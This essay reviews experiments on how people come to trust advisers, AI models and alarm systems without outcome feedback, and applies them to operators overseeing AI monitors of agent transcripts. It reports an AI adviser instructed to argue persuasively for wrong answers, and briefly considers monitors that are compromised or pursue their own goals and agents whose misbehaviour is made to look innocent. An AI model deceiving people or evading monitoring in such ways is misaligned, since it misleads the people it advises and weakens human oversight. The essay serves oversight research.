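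An operator who opens only alerts is in much the same position as the recruiter who hires only graduates. Reading a silent transcript is like hiring someone without a degree. It takes effort and will probably turn up nothing, but it is the only way to find out that a belief about silence is wrong. Elwin's results suggest that an operator whose job is to clear alerts will read fewer silent transcripts than one whose job is to find out how good the monitor is.

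### Judging an adviser

An operator also has to form an opinion of the monitor itself. The closest laboratory equivalent is a judge-adviser task. A participant, the judge, gives a first answer, sees an adviser's answer and then gives a final one. When the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far the judge moves:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

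If a judge and an adviser make independent errors and neither systematically guesses too high or too low, the best weight for the judge to put on the advice is the variance of the judge's errors divided by the sum of both variances. That weight is 50% for an equally good adviser and 80% for one whose errors are typically half as large as the judge's.

People usually give advice less weight than they should. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured the weight people gave advice in three studies and their willingness to pay for it in a fourth, and found that judges favoured their own opinions. Jaquiery notes in *Context of advice*, a doctoral thesis chapter, that judges gave advice less than the best weight in experiments like these, where researchers can work out what that weight is.

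Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers acquired reputations quickly and that a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain. An operator who investigates a monitor's alerts sees every false alarm but hardly any of the misses, and so could quickly lose trust in the alerts while still trusting the monitor when it is silent.

People may also judge an adviser by how confident it seems when they cannot check its record. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found in one study that confident but inaccurate advisers received low credibility ratings. In a second study, where information about the advisers' accuracy was unavailable or costly, confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate.

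### Learning who is accurate without being told

Pescetelli and Yeung removed this shortcut by making all their advisers sound confident equally often. In their first experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, then said which contained more and how sure they were. The computer adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. After answering, participants heard one of four advisers, each represented by a photograph and a recorded voice, and could revise their answer and their confidence. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the other half were never told which answers were right.

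Two of the advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Within each pair, one was well calibrated, which here meant always being right after saying "I'm sure", while the other's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Each participant met each adviser 100 times, over 10 blocks of trials, and rated the advisers after every second block. Pescetelli and Yeung combined these ratings into a competence score. They also measured influence, defined as how far an adviser shifted a participant's confidence towards the advice.

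Across all 46 participants, more accurate advisers received higher competence ratings (p = 0.003), as did better calibrated ones (p = 0.001). Neither effect differed detectably between people with and without feedback. When Pescetelli and Yeung analysed the two groups' ratings separately, both effects were clear in the feedback group but fell short of significance in the no-feedback group (p = 0.07 for accuracy and 0.05 for calibration). The influence results were stronger, with accurate advisers and calibrated advisers having more influence in each group separately.

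People without feedback let better advisers influence them more, but the experiment can't show that they learned as well as people with feedback. With 23 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The task was also hard for anyone who could only count agreements. By the agreement formula, a participant who is right 70% of the time should agree with an 80% accurate adviser about 62 times in 100 and with a 60% accurate one about 54 times. By chance, roughly one participant in ten would agree more often with the less accurate adviser. A weak effect in the ratings is therefore about what one would expect even from people who counted carefully.

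At the end of each block, all participants, including the no-feedback group, saw the percentage of their final answers that were right. Operators may not have this information. The score could not show which adviser was better, but it gave participants a fair idea of their own accuracy, which people need to know to infer an adviser's accuracy from agreement.

### When advisers share the judge's mistakes

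In the first experiment, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants' errors. The second experiment, with another 46 people, used the four advisers described earlier, who were each accurate either 80% or 60% of the time and agreed with the participant either 80% or 60% of the time. Pescetelli and Yeung produced these rates by setting how often each adviser agreed when the participant was right and when the participant was wrong.

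The two most revealing advisers both agreed with 5.5 of every 7 correct answers the participant gave, but they differed when the participant was wrong. The accurate adviser who seldom agreed endorsed only 0.5 of every 3 wrong answers, and so could have corrected most of the participant's mistakes. The inaccurate adviser who often agreed endorsed 2.5 of every 3. To a participant without feedback, however, agreement with a wrong answer looks like support, and a correction looks like the adviser's error.

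The table gives each effect size as generalised eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in scores that the factor accounts for.

| Effect on participants | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's accuracy on competence ratings | 0.20 | None detected |
| Adviser's agreement on competence ratings | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Adviser's accuracy on influence | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Adviser's agreement on influence | 0.01 | 0.06 |

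People without feedback rated advisers by how often the advisers agreed with them. Their ratings did not reliably distinguish accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, but accurate advisers still influenced them slightly more (p = 0.05). Partial credit would produce this combination of a large effect of agreement and a small effect of accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that participants fell back on agreement when rating advisers because it was the easiest thing to remember.

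Participants who were told after every trial whether they had been wrong still rated agreeable advisers higher, and followed them more, than equally accurate advisers who disagreed more often. This preference looked weaker than in the group without feedback, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Advisers who had usually agreed with participants had more influence even when they disagreed, so participants were not just ignoring whatever advice contradicted them at that moment.

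The third experiment tested whether people's confidence affects what they learn from agreement. It used three advisers who were each right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant on 58% of trials, so someone who only counted agreements would rate them the same. They differed in when they agreed. If the participant was right and very sure, the "bias-sharing" adviser agreed 80% of the time, the unbiased adviser 70%, and the "anti-bias" adviser 60%. If the participant was right but unsure, the bias-sharing adviser agreed 60% of the time, the unbiased adviser 70%, and the anti-bias adviser 80%.

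The 25 people with feedback rated the anti-bias adviser highest and the bias-sharing one lowest, a significant difference. This preference was sensible because the anti-bias adviser gave them more information they did not already have. The 23 people without feedback rated the bias-sharing adviser highest and let it influence them most. Its lead was significant over the unbiased adviser but not over the anti-bias adviser (one-sided p = 0.07 for both ratings and influence).

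In the no-feedback group, the anti-bias adviser did slightly better than the unbiased one, though that difference could be due to chance. If confidence were the whole explanation, the anti-bias adviser should have come last. The experiment supports the idea that people learn most from agreement when they feel sure, but the full ranking of the advisers does not fit that idea.

Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated groups of people who advised one another. When the simulated people made independent errors and received no feedback, the more accurate ones earned more trust, although poor performers were worse at telling accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. Advice usually helped, and giving less weight to distrusted advisers reduced the damage from bad advice. When some of the simulated people shared a bias, those people came to trust each other and distrust everyone else, but only if feedback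 was absent. A team that chose among several monitors by comparing their verdicts with its own could similarly end up keeping the monitors that shared its biases.

### How monitoring differs from these tasks

The experiments reproduce a central part of an operator's situation, in that people made repeated decisions and saw few or no outcomes. They still developed preferences that changed what they did. But every trial in the dot task had a right answer for each adviser to find, and the two possible answers were equally common. In the selection tasks, good cases made up at least 20% of the total, at least 200 times the base rate in the transcript example.

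That difference changes how much a person can learn from experience. After 100 meetings with an adviser, Pescetelli and Yeung's participants had seen about 60 agreements and 40 disagreements. After 100 randomly chosen transcripts, an overseer would have seen about one alert, probably a false one. It would take around 9,200 transcripts to produce 100 alerts. About 8 of those would be true, and the monitor would have missed about one other real case. The overseer would therefore have only about nine real cases from which to judge the monitor's hit rate, even if they could recognise all of them.

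Participants also had to be able to judge each case themselves. They answered before hearing the adviser's answer, and the experimenters kept their accuracy well above chance. Operators often see the monitor's verdict first, and they never form their own view of most cases it does not flag. Some could not, because the evidence is too long or too technical. Without their own judgements, operators cannot count how often the monitor agrees with them or check its verdicts against the answers they are confident in.

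Constructivist coding could make this worse. A recruiter fills in missing outcomes from their own expectations, but an operator with no independent view may have only the monitor's verdict to use. The operator would then remember each case the monitor didn't flag as one in which nothing was wrong, and the monitor would seem to have been right every time. None of these experiments tested that possibility, because the participants always had some judgement of their own.

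Finally, the advisers in the dot task had human faces and voices, and an attempt to replicate the learning effect with AI advisers failed.

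## Experiments with AI advisers whose accuracy is not revealed

Two sets of experiments have tested how people come to rely on an AI adviser when they never learn whether its advice is right. In the 2021 experiments, people relied more on a model that had often agreed with them. In the 2026 experiments, people without feedback relied as much on an adviser that had always been wrong as on one that had always been right. These results are compatible because the 2026 experiments removed the clue people had used in 2021, which was how often the AI agreed with them.

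### Models that agree when people feel sure

In the 2021 experiments by Lu and Yin, online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. For each case, the workers read 22 facts about the pair, made a first prediction, saw a model's prediction and then made a final one. They could earn a $1 bonus if a randomly picked final prediction was right.

Lu and Yin used a pilot study, in which 315 people judged 214 cases and rated their confidence, to identify cases people usually felt sure about. Experiment 1 began with 20 of these cases. The majority of pilot participants had been right on 14 of them and wrong on 6. Each of the 301 new participants saw one of three models, which agreed with the pilot majority on 100%, 70% or 40% of the 20 cases. All three models were right on 70% of the cases.

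To keep accuracy constant, Lu and Yin changed the models' predictions in pairs. Each time they made a model disagree with the majority on a case the majority had got right, they also made it disagree on a case the majority had got wrong. The model that agreed with the majority most often therefore repeated all six of the majority's mistakes, while the model that agreed least often corrected all six but got six other cases wrong.

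Participants then judged ten more cases that people usually felt unsure about. All three models made the same predictions on these cases, and participants never learned whether they or the model had been right. When the model contradicted their first prediction, participants whose model had agreed with them most in the earlier cases switched to its answer more often than those whose model had agreed with them least. The difference was about half a standard deviation (p = 0.004). They also thought their model was more accurate, competent and reliable.

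Agreement made people rely more on predictions, whether right or wrong, but did not make them better at choosing when to follow the model.

The agreement formula from earlier would not have helped them, because it assumes independent errors. For a judge who is right 70% of the time, it gives accuracies of 175%, which is impossible, 100% and 25% for these three models.

### What changes when people learn the model's accuracy

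In Experiment 2, the model agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% of the first 20 cases and was right on either 50% or 80% of them. Lu and Yin then told all 466 participants how accurate the model had been. People who saw the higher figure relied on the model 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations more in the next ten cases. How often the model had agreed with them no longer had a detectable overall effect.

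Among people whose model had been 80% accurate, those who had agreed with it more often even seemed to rely on it slightly less, though this difference could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that participants also learned about their own accuracy from the model's accuracy figure. The limits on disagreement between two monitors also apply to a person and a model. Someone who disagrees with an 80% accurate model on half of all cases can have been right on at most 70% of all cases. Someone who disagrees with it on only a fifth of cases may have been right every time, and so has less reason to defer to it.

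Experiment 2 does not prove that a single accuracy figure cancels the effect of agreement. It compared models that agreed with people on 50% and 80% of cases, a gap half as wide as the one between 40% and 100% that produced the clear difference in Experiment 1. People who had learned that their model was 80% accurate still rated it as more competent and reliable if it had agreed with them more often.

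Even case-by-case feedback may leave some of this preference in place. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) compared equally accurate decision aids, some of which were wrong on cases that most people get wrong and others on cases that most people get right. Across the experiments, 901 participants each judged 25 cases and learned after each one whether they and the aid had been right. In the next 25 cases, without feedback, they were more likely to accept advice that contradicted their own judgment if the aid's mistakes resembled human ones. They also considered such an aid more accurate.

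One explanation is that a mistake on an easy case looks absurd and so counts for more. However, an aid that makes the same mistakes as its user can correct few of them. The aids that made unusual mistakes contradicted people more often, so they still changed more decisions overall. They also improved people's accuracy slightly more.

People also respond to agreement within an AI system. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested a system that combined several kinds of input and showed users what each kind suggested. Participants followed the system's final advice more when the separate outputs agreed, although the advice was right 75% of the time either way. Operators could likewise trust an alert too much when it shows three detectors in agreement, if all three use the same underlying model.

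### How confidence changes the effect of agreement

The partial-credit rule described earlier predicts that agreement raises trust most, and disagreement lowers it most, when people are sure of their own answer. Lu and Yin tested these predictions separately in Experiment 3. They showed 402 participants 12 cases without feedback, and the model matched the majority on eight. They chose the cases so that people would feel either sure or unsure about six of the eight agreements, and either sure or unsure about the four disagreements. In every version the model was right on 10 of the 12 cases.

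Neither prediction held in general. Disagreeing with the model on cases they felt sure about made people rely on it less (p = 0.002 for switching) if they had also felt sure about the cases where they agreed with it. If they had felt unsure about the cases where they agreed, these disagreements had no detectable effect on their reliance.

The participants' estimates of accuracy suggest a reason. People who had felt unsure during the agreements gave lower estimates of both the model's accuracy and their own, and their reliance roughly followed the difference between the two. This makes sense because someone deciding whether to switch needs to know who is more likely to be right, and partial credit provides an estimate only of the model's accuracy.

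An operator who finds most transcripts hard to judge might react the same way. If the monitor gives a clearly wrong verdict on one of the few transcripts the operator understands, the operator may still think the monitor is the better judge of the rest.

This result is less certain than the one from Experiment 1. The four groups agreed with the model at different rates, so Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 people who had agreed with it on at most 8 of the 12 cases. The choice of cases affected who met that condition, so the remaining groups may have differed in other ways.

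### When agreement makes people surer of themselves

An operator can also take a monitor's agreement as a sign of their own skill. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked online workers to predict whether police would rearrest defendants within three years. Ten of the first 15 cases were hard cases on which people tended to disagree. The researchers switched between two real models, which were almost equally accurate but gave opposite predictions on these cases, so that the tool agreed with a participant's first prediction on nine, five or one of the ten.

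Some participants learned the outcome after each case and others did not. Without outcome feedback, people whose tool had agreed with them five times rated their confidence in their own predictions 0.38 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people whose tool had agreed once (p < 0.01). Confidence was another 0.17 points higher among people whose tool had agreed nine times, but that difference could be due to chance. With outcome feedback, agreement had no detectable effect on confidence.

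Agreement affected reliance less consistently. In 15 further cases, people who had received no feedback relied on the tool somewhat more after five agreements than after one, mainly on hard cases. Their reliance was not detectably higher after nine agreements than after five. Outcome feedback lowered reliance. When the tool had agreed with people only once, their predictions matched the tool's on 66% of the later cases if they had received feedback and on 76% if they had not.

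This conflicts with Lu and Yin less than it seems to. Participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases, and a tool's agreement with someone who is guessing is not evidence of its accuracy, so they had little reason to rely on it more after it agreed with them. They had no better reason to become more confident in themselves, but without feedback they did. Fogliato and colleagues had also told all participants that the tool's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that a stated risk of 70% corresponds to rearrest in about 70% of such cases. Participants could base their reliance on that instead of on agreement.

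### A conversational adviser with a good or bad record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) held agreement constant and varied whether the adviser was right. Students at a US university answered 30 questions about physics, logic, probability and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (the answer is forwards). The students got about half right.

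The students then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser and answered them again. The adviser was GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers had instructed it to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, whether or not that answer was true. The students knew only that the adviser might not always be correct.

Jones and colleagues varied the adviser's accuracy over the first four conversations, so that it argued for the right answer in all four, in two, or in none. In the fifth, the adviser always contradicted the student's first answer, and they measured how often the student switched. The 123 students in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in Experiment 2 never did. In both experiments, the last question was one the student had felt very unsure about.

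The table shows how often students switched to the adviser's answer on the last question.

| Experiment | Outcome feedback | Adviser right on all four earlier questions | Right on two | Right on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
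| 3, bare hint | Yes | 25% | Not tested | 6% |
| 3, bare hint | No | 19% | Not tested | 16% |

Students relied more on the adviser with the perfect record than on the one that had always been wrong, but only when they received feedback. Even with feedback, an adviser that had been wrong all four times persuaded 61% of students, compared with the roughly 40% who might have switched by chance because they felt so unsure.

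Experiments 1 and 2 used different students at different times, so something other than feedback might have caused the difference in results. Experiment 3 removed this problem by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also used a harder test of persuasion. The last question was now the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

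The pattern was the same. In conversations with feedback, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 67% of students and the one that had always been wrong 21%. Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 48% and the one that had always been right 38%, but with only 97 students in that comparison, this difference could easily be due to chance. The result is compatible with anything from a lead of about 30 points for the bad adviser to about 10 points for the good one. Students without feedback may therefore have learned a little about the adviser, but much less than students with feedback, for whom the gap between the two advisers was 46 points.

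Half of the students in Experiment 3 saw a single message with the adviser's answer instead of having a conversation. These messages were much less persuasive overall than conversations (17% against 42%), but here too the adviser's record mattered only when students received feedback. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that people with feedback were mainly learning how useful the adviser's answer was as a cue, rather than building a relationship with the adviser through conversation.

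A bare hint resembles an alert with no explanation. If the result carries over to monitors, operators would be more likely to comply with alerts that include a written explanation. Without feedback, this would happen whether the monitor was good or bad.

### Whether trust starts high

Jones and colleagues concluded that trust starts high and is "lost rather than gained". They had expected people to be wary of the adviser at first and to rely on it more as it proved reliable. In Experiment 2, where students never saw the right answers, the adviser's success did not change systematically from one conversation to the next. At the end, it was about as successful as the adviser in Experiment 1 whose perfect record students could see.

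Experiment 4 compared AI advisers with human ones. Its 263 decision-makers, recruited online, all received feedback. They discussed the questions with either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, who also had to argue for a set answer. In the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it contradicted and human advisers persuaded 50%. After four right answers, GPT-5 persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. After two right and two wrong answers, it persuaded 55%.

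The evidence that people lose trust is stronger than the evidence that they do not gain it. In the comparison between 83% and 90%, the adviser was usually right in the first conversation but only about half the time in the last, when it had a harder case to argue. When Jones and colleagues used a fairer starting point, GPT-5's success rate rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04), although the evidence of an increase was weaker in another version of the analysis (p = 0.10).

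Experiment 3 also suggests that people trust an adviser more when they have seen that it was right. The adviser that had been right four times then argued for a wrong answer to a question that the student had got right. It persuaded 67% of the students who had seen the correct answers to the earlier questions, but only 38% of those who had not. Feedback had therefore made students more vulnerable when an accurate adviser became unreliable. An operator who had confirmed a long run of correct alerts could be slow to notice if a software update made the monitor worse.

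Human advisers gained little from a good record, even with feedback. They persuaded 51% of people after four right answers and 45% after two. Jones and colleagues suggest that many advisers did not understand the answers they had to defend, so poor explanations may have cancelled out the benefit of a good record.

### Why noticing errors did not reduce reliance

Students without feedback resisted some of the bad advice. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, an adviser that was always right changed students' answers 83% of the time when it contradicted them, while one that was always wrong did so 53% of the time. The gap was similar in the first conversation, when the adviser had no record, so students must have been reacting to its argument.

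They could do this mainly when they felt sure of their answer. Across all four experiments, arguing for the truth gave the AI adviser an advantage of about 17 percentage points with people who were 90% confident, but only about 1 point with people who were 50% confident. Bare hints showed no such advantage, presumably because they contained no reasoning for a knowledgeable person to find fault with.

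At the end of Experiment 2, students rated how often the adviser had said something wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without feedback, the average was 3.0 for the adviser that had always been right, and 4.0 for both the one that had been right half the time and the one that had always been wrong. With feedback, the averages were 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6. Students without feedback seem to have realised that a bad adviser made mistakes, but not how many.

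Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Feedback may have turned a disagreement into a known error. The researchers also point out that the ratings may not show an independent awareness of errors, because students who remembered rejecting the adviser's answers may simply have concluded that it was often wrong.

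The last question in Experiment 2 was also poorly suited to detecting mild distrust. Students' average confidence in their first answer was 23%, on a scale where 0% meant guessing, which corresponds to roughly a 62% chance of being right. A student who thought the adviser was right more often than that had good reason to switch, even after noticing a mistake or two.

This cannot explain Experiment 3, where students felt almost certain of their answer to the last question and nearly half still gave it up for an adviser that had been wrong every time. The gap between true and false arguments had widened over the earlier conversations without feedback, as it might if students were learning to distrust the bad adviser, but it was gone on the last question.

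An overseer might similarly reject a monitor's verdicts on several transcripts they understand well and still accept its verdicts on transcripts they don't. This is reasonable only if the monitor is more reliable on the transcripts the overseer finds hard to judge.

### Why people learned more about human advisers

Pescetelli and Yeung found that better advisers gained more influence even without feedback, and Yaniv and Kleinberger also reported that people could learn how good an adviser was without it. Jones and colleagues give several reasons why their participants did not learn this.

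People can learn more about an adviser from numerical advice than from a choice between two answers. Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants estimated the years of historical events, and their advisers gave both a year and a range. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 clearly knows little about it, and one who gives a range from 1100 to 2020 is unsure. An estimate close to the right year may also help people remember what they half know. A wrong answer to a two-way question looks less implausible, and a conversational AI can make up a convincing explanation for it.

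Jones and colleagues also ensured that students could not judge an adviser's accuracy by how often it agreed with them. Before the first four conversations, each student had been confidently right about two of the questions and confidently wrong about the other two. The adviser that was always right agreed with the two correct answers and contradicted the two mistakes. The adviser that was always wrong did the opposite. Each adviser therefore agreed with a confident student twice and disagreed twice, so partial credit would give both a score of 50%. In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, by contrast, better advisers agreed with participants more often, especially when the participants felt sure.

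The experiments therefore show how little people learn when their own judgement cannot help them. The questions were unusually misleading, and students were wrong 45% of the time when they were at least 90% confident in an answer. Many operators are probably better placed, because they are right more often when they feel sure. However, an operator facing misbehaviour designed to look innocent could be in much the same position as the students.

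The students also had much less experience with their advisers. Each student talked to a single adviser and had only four conversations with it before the final test, while Pescetelli and Yeung's participants met each of four advisers 100 times and could compare them. Four cases are enough to tell an adviser that is always right from one that is always wrong if someone reveals the answers. They would be far too few for anyone who had to rely on agreement instead, even if agreement had been informative.

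### How far the results apply to monitors

All the participants were students or online workers, and none was responsible for a real system. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for correct answers, so their participants had little reason to try hard to spot mistakes. Lu and Yin did pay a bonus, and their participants still used agreement as a guide. Data quality is a particular concern in Fogliato and colleagues' study, where 369 of the 862 people recruited failed the attention checks.

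There is little evidence here that experts do better. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who reported more training in a subject gave more accurate first answers but were no better at resisting the adviser. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat better at resisting it.

The adviser in those experiments was also trying to mislead people whenever it argued for a wrong answer, while an ordinary monitor just makes mistakes. Participants could not tell deception from error. Even with feedback, they rated an adviser that had always been wrong about as likely to be mistaken (5.7 out of 7) as to be following instructions to mislead them (5.9). This matters if the monitor is an AI model that might be compromised or have its own goals, because an overseer who mistakes deliberate deception for error may respond too mildly.

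The biggest difference between these experiments and monitoring is that the advisers gave advice rather than alerts. In the experiments on agreement and records, as in the dot task, people judged each case before receiving advice, which operators often do not do. The advisers also gave advice on every case, so the results are relevant to compliance with alerts but not to how people come to rely on a monitor when it gives no alert.

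## Alarm and control-room experiments with unverified alerts

Long before language models, psychologists studied trust in machines by having volunteers run simulated factories and aircraft, usually while also doing other work. Many of the machines stayed silent unless they detected a problem, so these experiments can show how people respond to silence as well as to alerts.

### Simulated plants with visible faults

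The early experiments concerned automatic controllers rather than monitors. In *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, Lee and Moray (1992) had volunteers run a simulated pasteurisation plant. The volunteers could leave the pumps to automatic controllers or set them by hand, and they rated their trust in the controllers as they went. Occasionally, a fault made a pump run at the wrong rate.

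In a regression model, changes in trust depended on the plant's performance and on the faults. Trust fell over several runs of the plant and took time to recover after a fault had gone. Lee and Moray suggested that operators choose between automatic and manual control by comparing their trust in the controller with their confidence in themselves. Lu and Yin's participants seem to have similarly compared the model's accuracy with their own.

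Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, also used a pasteurisation plant. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered that trust, even if it did not affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component but not to separate components. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and switched to manual control when they did not.

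How trust develops remains partly uncertain. Muir and Moray described it as resting first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. But when Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated Muir and Moray's procedure with students in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did.

In these plants, operators' trust could change with the faults because they could see the effects on the pumps and on the amount of product. Many people who oversee AI see no such signs. If a monitor misses misbehaviour, the agent may still finish its task and the result may look normal.

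Muir and Moray also found that operators watched the automation less when they trusted it more. Watching less does little harm if faults soon show up in the output, but if faults are visible only to someone who is looking, an operator who trusts a monitor too much will have fewer chances to learn that the trust is misplaced.

### Alerts that nobody could check

In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010), 56 participants worked in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system inspected each container of finished product and showed a red or green light. Participants decided whether to repair the container or let it pass, and the light was their only information about the container. At the same time, they did sums to order chemicals. They gained two points for each right decision about a container, lost two for each wrong one,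 and gained 1.5 for each correct order.

Every group had the same alarm, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. Only the base rate differed between groups, ranging from 5% to 81% of containers, which raised the positive predictive value from 10% to 90%.

In a practice session with 100 containers, a sound marked each wrong decision participants made. They then estimated how many times the alarm had been right and wrong. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), which appears to describe the same experiment in more detail, adds that participants then saw the true figures. During the main task, they learned only their overall score after each block of 100 containers, so they had a fair idea of how often the alarm was right but could not tell whether a particular alert was correct.

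The table compares the alarm's true reliability with participants' estimates after practice, and shows what they did in the second block. "Nearly all" means at least 90% of alerts.

| Alerts that were right | Average estimate | People who ignored nearly all alerts | People who followed some | People who followed nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Too high | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 30% | No clear error | 5 | 5 | 1 |
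| 50% | No clear error | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 70% | Too low | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 90% | Too low | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The estimates rose almost in a straight line with the true figures, but people with very good or very bad alerts gave estimates too close to the middle. This may reflect memory errors more than preconceptions. In the 10% group, only about 4 of the 42 practice alerts were right, so someone who remembered 6 would have estimated 14%. There is also more room near the end of a scale to err towards the middle than away from it.

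A hundred cases with feedback were enough for people to learn roughly how often alerts were right. The experiment does not show what they would have believed without that practice.

Wiczorek and Manzey also tested the common theory that people respond more to alarms they think are more reliable because they trust them more. The ratings did not support this theory. Perceived reliability correlated strongly with the share of alerts people followed (0.65) but only weakly with their trust in the alerts (0.30), and trust correlated weakly with the share followed (0.35). If these relationships are linear, trust accounts for only about 8% of the effect of perceived reliability on the share followed.

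Trust was lowest in the group whose alerts were right half the time, and somewhat higher in the groups whose alerts were usually wrong. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people were rating how predictable the alerts were. Someone who knows that nine alerts in ten are false knows what to expect. A linear analysis can miss part of the influence of a trust rating that doesn't rise steadily with reliability, so the result doesn't prove that trust is irrelevant. But it suggests that surveys of overseers' trust in their monitor could poorly predict whether they act on its alerts.

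### Why following a share of the alerts is a poor strategy

Probability matching means responding to about the same share of alerts as one believes to be true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students alerts during a demanding coordination task. The alerts were right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rates to these probabilities, and about 10% responded to all alerts or none.

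Matching leads to more mistakes than a fixed rule, even though it feels like a sensible compromise. Suppose 70 of 100 alerts are right and the operator can't tell which. An operator who follows every alert makes 70 right decisions. An operator who follows 70 alerts at random will follow 49 of the true ones and ignore 9 of the false ones, for a total of 58 right decisions. With the points from the chemical plant, the first operator would earn 80 and the second 32.

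In general, if a share p of alerts is right and the operator follows a random share r of them, then

share of right decisions = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r).

For any given p, this is a straight line in r, so following every alert or following none is always at least as good as following a random share of them, even if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If both kinds are equally bad, the operator should follow every alert when p is above 50% and none when it is below. If a missed problem does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary response, the cut-off falls to 10%.

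The monitor in the transcript example has a positive predictive value of about 8%. If an overseer could not read the transcripts and suspended the agent on a random 8% of alerts, they would stop about 7 of the 90 flagged cases of misbehaviour and interrupt about 83 harmless tasks.

Following some alerts at random can make sense if the operator learns something from the outcome. An operator who investigates a random tenth of all alerts can estimate how many of the rest are true. In the chemical plant, responding to an alert revealed nothing, so operators did not get this benefit.

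*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, a study of choices for money, found that people kept matching even when there was no pattern they could use. This is evidence against the defense, made by some researchers, that matching is an attempt to find patterns in the outcomes. The study also found that many of those who matched rated the fixed rule as better once someone described it to them. People who matched scored lower on the cognitive reflection test, whose questions tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. Matching therefore seems to be a first reaction that people often fail to reconsider.

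Averages can make matching look more common than it is. In the chemical plant, participants followed about 16%, 30% and 47% of alerts in the groups where 10%, 30% and 50% were right. The individual results in the table show that these averages were close to matching largely because they combined people who ignored nearly all alerts with people who followed many. Those who followed some of the alerts in these three groups followed 20%, 47% and 66% on average, more than matching would predict. Overall, 35 of the 56 participants followed or ignored nearly all of their alerts.

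That is a much larger share than the 10% that Bliss and colleagues reported. Whether people can check alerts may help explain the difference. Manzey and colleagues cite a later review by Bliss of earlier experiments, in which at most 12% of people used an all-or-none strategy when they could check alerts, but up to 52% did when they could not. These were separate experiments, so other differences between them may have contributed.

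The cry-wolf effect occurs when people stop responding to alerts, or respond more slowly, after many false ones. In the chemical plant, ignoring alerts that were usually false was a good strategy because it produced more correct decisions and left more time for the orders, but it also left every true alert unanswered. When a miss would do much more harm than a false alarm, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond to every alert.

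Cafarelli and Hansman (1998), in *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*, studied F-16 pilots flying a realistic simulator with a missile warning sensor. As false alarms became more frequent, pilots trusted the sensor less and reacted to it more slowly, so more missiles hit their aircraft. Even pilots who expressed little trust preferred to keep some of the automation on, presumably because the task was so hard and dangerous without it.

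### What changes when operators can check

Manzey and colleagues ran three more experiments in the same plant, but now participants could check the alarm by opening an image of the container. The image always showed the container's actual state. Opening and reading it took about eight seconds, during which participants could not work on their orders.

In the first of these experiments, with 80 people, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. People checked most alerts in every group except the one whose alerts were right 90% of the time. In the two groups with the least reliable alerts, only 2 of 32 people ignored more than half of them. People made better decisions with unreliable alerts than with reliable ones. They judged about 98% of alerts correctly when only 10% were true, because they checked nearly all of them, and about 87% when 90% were true, because they often followed the alert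 without checking.

Under the experiment's scoring, the first group checked too much. In the groups with mostly false alerts, people who could not check completed an order about every ten seconds, so an eight-second check lost a little over one point in missed orders. A check that corrected a mistake gained four points, but if only 10% of alerts were right, checking instead of ignoring them gained an average of 0.4 points before subtracting the missed orders. The gain would roughly equal the loss if 30% of alerts were right.

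The people whose alerts were 90% right faced the same 10% risk of error if they simply followed an alert, and most of them accepted that risk more often. People seem to mind ignoring a true alert more than acting on a false one, even when the penalty is the same. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant scenario may have made misses seem more dangerous, or that people generally find it easier to forgive a mistake they made by following a machine.

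People also adjusted how often they checked green lights, which meant the alarm had detected no problem. They checked almost none when 2% of green lights were wrong, but about 40% when 7% were. Here too, they had learned the alarm's error rates in practice and then seen the true figures. An operator who has no figure for misses cannot react to such a change.

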